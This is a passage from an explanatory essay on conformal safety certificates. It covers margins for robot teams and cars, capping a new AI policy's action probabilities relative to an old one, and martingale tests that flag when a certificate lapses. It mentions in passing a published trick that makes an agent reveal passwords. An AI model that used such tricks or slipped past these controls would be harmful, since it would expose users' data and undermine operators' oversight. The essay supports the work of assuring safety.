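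*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) combines errors in this way for teams of robots. It reduces each mission to one error per type of robot. If the operator requires at least four of five robots to stay within their limits, that error is the second-largest of the five. Robots on the same mission may influence one another in any way, because the method compares whole missions. As in the work on cars, each new margin allows for how much the update could change the errors, so the guarantee holds after every update.

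Cherenson and Panagou's formula also makes strict targets more practical. If an operator wants 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of missions exceed the margin, it requires about 3,000 recorded runs, while the formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use requires about 1.5 million. The robots in these missions all belong to one team, so the operator knows their software and can bound their reactions more easily than those of strangers.

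### Where the bound on reactions comes from

For pedestrians, nobody knows κ in advance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from limits on how much a small difference at one moment can affect the next. These effects accumulate, and the bound can grow exponentially with the length of the encounter. If a difference in the pedestrian's position can grow by 10% per step, the bound contains a factor of about 1,200 for 50 steps and 140,000 for 100. With such a high κ, the rule would hardly narrow the margin.

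They therefore suggest estimating κ from data by trying several margins and taking the steepest change observed. Under certain conditions, this gives a valid bound on κ with a known confidence level. But with real pedestrians, the operator would have to try narrow margins on the road to find out whether they are safe. A simulator avoids the danger only if the simulated pedestrians react like real ones.

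The theory also covers only reactions that follow a fixed rule for how a pedestrian responds to the car's movements during an encounter, such as stepping aside when the car comes close. It doesn't cover changes to the rule itself, which happen if people learn over several months that the car always brakes.

Slow reactions can break the guarantee even if κ is correct. Suppose that people are used to a margin of 2 metres, that T(r) = 1.5 − 0.5r, and that the needed margin moves only a fifth of the way towards T(r) between updates. The rule with κ = 0.5 then gives:

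| Update | New margin | Margin needed at the next measurement | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

The third update barely changes the margin, so the rule allows for almost no reaction, even though people are still responding to the first two updates. The operator could wait for people to finish reacting before each measurement, as with delayed retraining.

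### Planning for the worst reaction

An operator who can bound people's behaviour under every possible policy does not need to recalibrate. In the example with T(r) = 1.5 − 0.5r, the car never needs more than 1.5 metres, whichever margin it uses. A fixed margin of 1.5 metres is therefore safe from the first day, without an estimate of κ, but it adds half a metre of unnecessary distance compared with the stable margin of 1 metre.

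Planning for the worst case can require a much wider margin when that case is extreme. The drone's starting margin of 8 metres was about eight times as wide as its final one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use worst-case planning to find a safe starting margin, then use data to reduce it. This seems the best use of worst-case planning, since an operator who stops updating at any point still has the last certified margin.

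Information about the surroundings can also narrow the margin. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the car observes a feature of its environment, such as traffic density, and artificial prediction errors are generated for that condition. The method then widens the margin to allow for the difference between artificial and real errors. It was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, where the feature was their sideways speed. The method met its 90% target in ten environments, five of which were not used in training. Margins calibrated in a single environment led to frequent collisions when the car could not correct its route on the way.

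This covers a change that the car can observe but did not cause. Rahaman and colleagues leave reactions to the car's own behaviour for future work. An operator could perhaps treat the number of its cars in a town as another feature of the environment, but would first need data from towns with different numbers of cars.

### From robots to general-purpose agents

Distance to a predicted path is not a useful measure of safety for a general-purpose AI agent, which may answer questions, write code and buy things for its user. But the operator can still limit how far a new version departs from an old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) does this by capping probabilities. The method starts from an old policy with an acceptable risk and a new policy that performs better but may be unsafe. For each action, it caps the new policy's probability at c times the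 old policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose an assistant can give a cautious answer, which never does harm, or a bold one, which does harm 20% of the time. The old version gives bold answers 5% of the time, so its risk is 1%. The new version would give them 50% of the time, so its risk would be 10%, but the operator accepts at most 4%. With c = 2.5, the probability of a bold answer falls from 50% to 12.5%, and the probability of a cautious answer stays at 50%. After rescaling, 20% of answers are bold and the risk is exactly 4%.

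The operator can estimate the risk without knowing the 20% in advance. Out of 1,000 answers from the old version, about 50 were bold and 10 did harm. The capped version gives bold answers four times as often, so each harmful record counts four times, and the estimated risk is 40 in 1,000. The method searches upwards from the smallest cap and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the limit. It adds an allowance for the next answer, so it would choose a cap slightly below 2.5.

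Prinster and colleagues tested this on a very small language model, with 14 million parameters, which proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. The cap let the researchers control this share, and the search found slightly better sequences when they allowed somewhat more than 60% of proposals to break the rules. In three tasks where a program chose which data to collect, violations stayed at the 20% limit. The researchers also removed false claims from medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, using a related method that filters finished answers without changing the policy. Calculating the exact weights for old records would take too much computation, so the policy experiments used approximations that the main theorem does not cover.

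The guarantee applies on average. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) builds on this work and seeks guarantees that hold with high probability when each policy helps determine the data for the next.

The cap accounts for changes in the agent's actions, but Prinster and colleagues assume the environment stays the same. In the notation of the previous section, their method controls F(π₀, π), the new policy's risk in the old environment. If users learn that the assistant has become bolder and bring it more dangerous questions, bold answers might do harm 40% of the time. The risk would then be 8%, twice the limit, and the old records would not show it.

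An operator could combine the cap with an allowance like the one used for cars. Suppose that each additional percentage point of bold answers raises the share of bold answers that do harm by at most one point. A version that gives bold answers 13.9% of the time would then have a risk of at most 13.9% × 28.9%, or about 4%. The allowance reduces the permitted share of bold answers from 20% to 13.9%. The operator would have to justify the one-point limit.

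Such a limit is hard to justify for a general-purpose agent. A pedestrian can only run so fast, but if one person publishes a trick that makes an agent reveal passwords, thousands of others can try it the same day. The number of attacks may then depend on whether the trick works rather than on how much the policy changed. A small update could cause a large jump in attacks, in which case no finite κ exists.

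A safe starting point is easier to find. It might be an earlier version, or one that asks a person before every important action. Prinster and colleagues accept any policy whose risk the operator is willing to bear. But the old version's records contain no information about the effects of actions it never took, such as transferring money, and a cap of c times zero forbids the new version from taking them.

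Long tasks cause a related problem. If the new version is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 steps, it is about 9,100 times as likely to take the whole sequence. A cap on this ratio for whole sequences would rule out almost everything new. The operator must also calculate the probability of each action. This is easy for a given text from a language model, but difficult if the agent could have reached the same action through many chains of reasoning.

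The work on cars also relies on repeating the same kind of encounter hundreds of times and measuring one distance in each. An agent's tasks vary much more, and its actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email, can change the situation in which the next task starts. An operator could create repeatable tasks in a test environment, but those tests would not reproduce how outsiders react to the agent in real use.

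Finally, somebody has to decide in advance which outcomes count as harm, and be able to recognise them. This was possible in the medical test because reference answers existed for checking each claim. If an assistant's operator counts data leaks and unauthorised payments, the certificate limits only those, and does not cover users gradually ceasing to check the assistant's work. The methods therefore suit narrow tasks, such as approving refunds below a fixed amount, much better than they suit an agent with open-ended access to a computer.

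### Certificates that can lapse

A certificate could also state when it stops applying. The margin rule for cars already limits each guarantee to a single update. Prinster and colleagues say their guarantee depends on a stable mix of requests, and they recommend recalibrating if the mix shifts. They point to conformal martingales as a way to detect a shift. These work like a series of bets against the assumption that new data resemble the old.

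In a simple version, the operator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that failures have become more common than the certificate allows. The odds are fair, so if the certificate still holds, the money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units. The certificate could lapse if the money reaches that level. The operator could then check after every run without raising the chance of a false alarm above 1%.

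Suppose the certificate permits the agent to exceed its margin in 10% of runs, and people's reactions raise the actual rate to 20%. If the operator doubles the money after each miss and multiplies it by 8/9 after every other run, it reaches 100 after roughly 100 runs. An increase in rare failures takes much longer to detect. If the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the best bets of this kind need about 12,000 runs to reach 100, and about 24 of those runs will fail.
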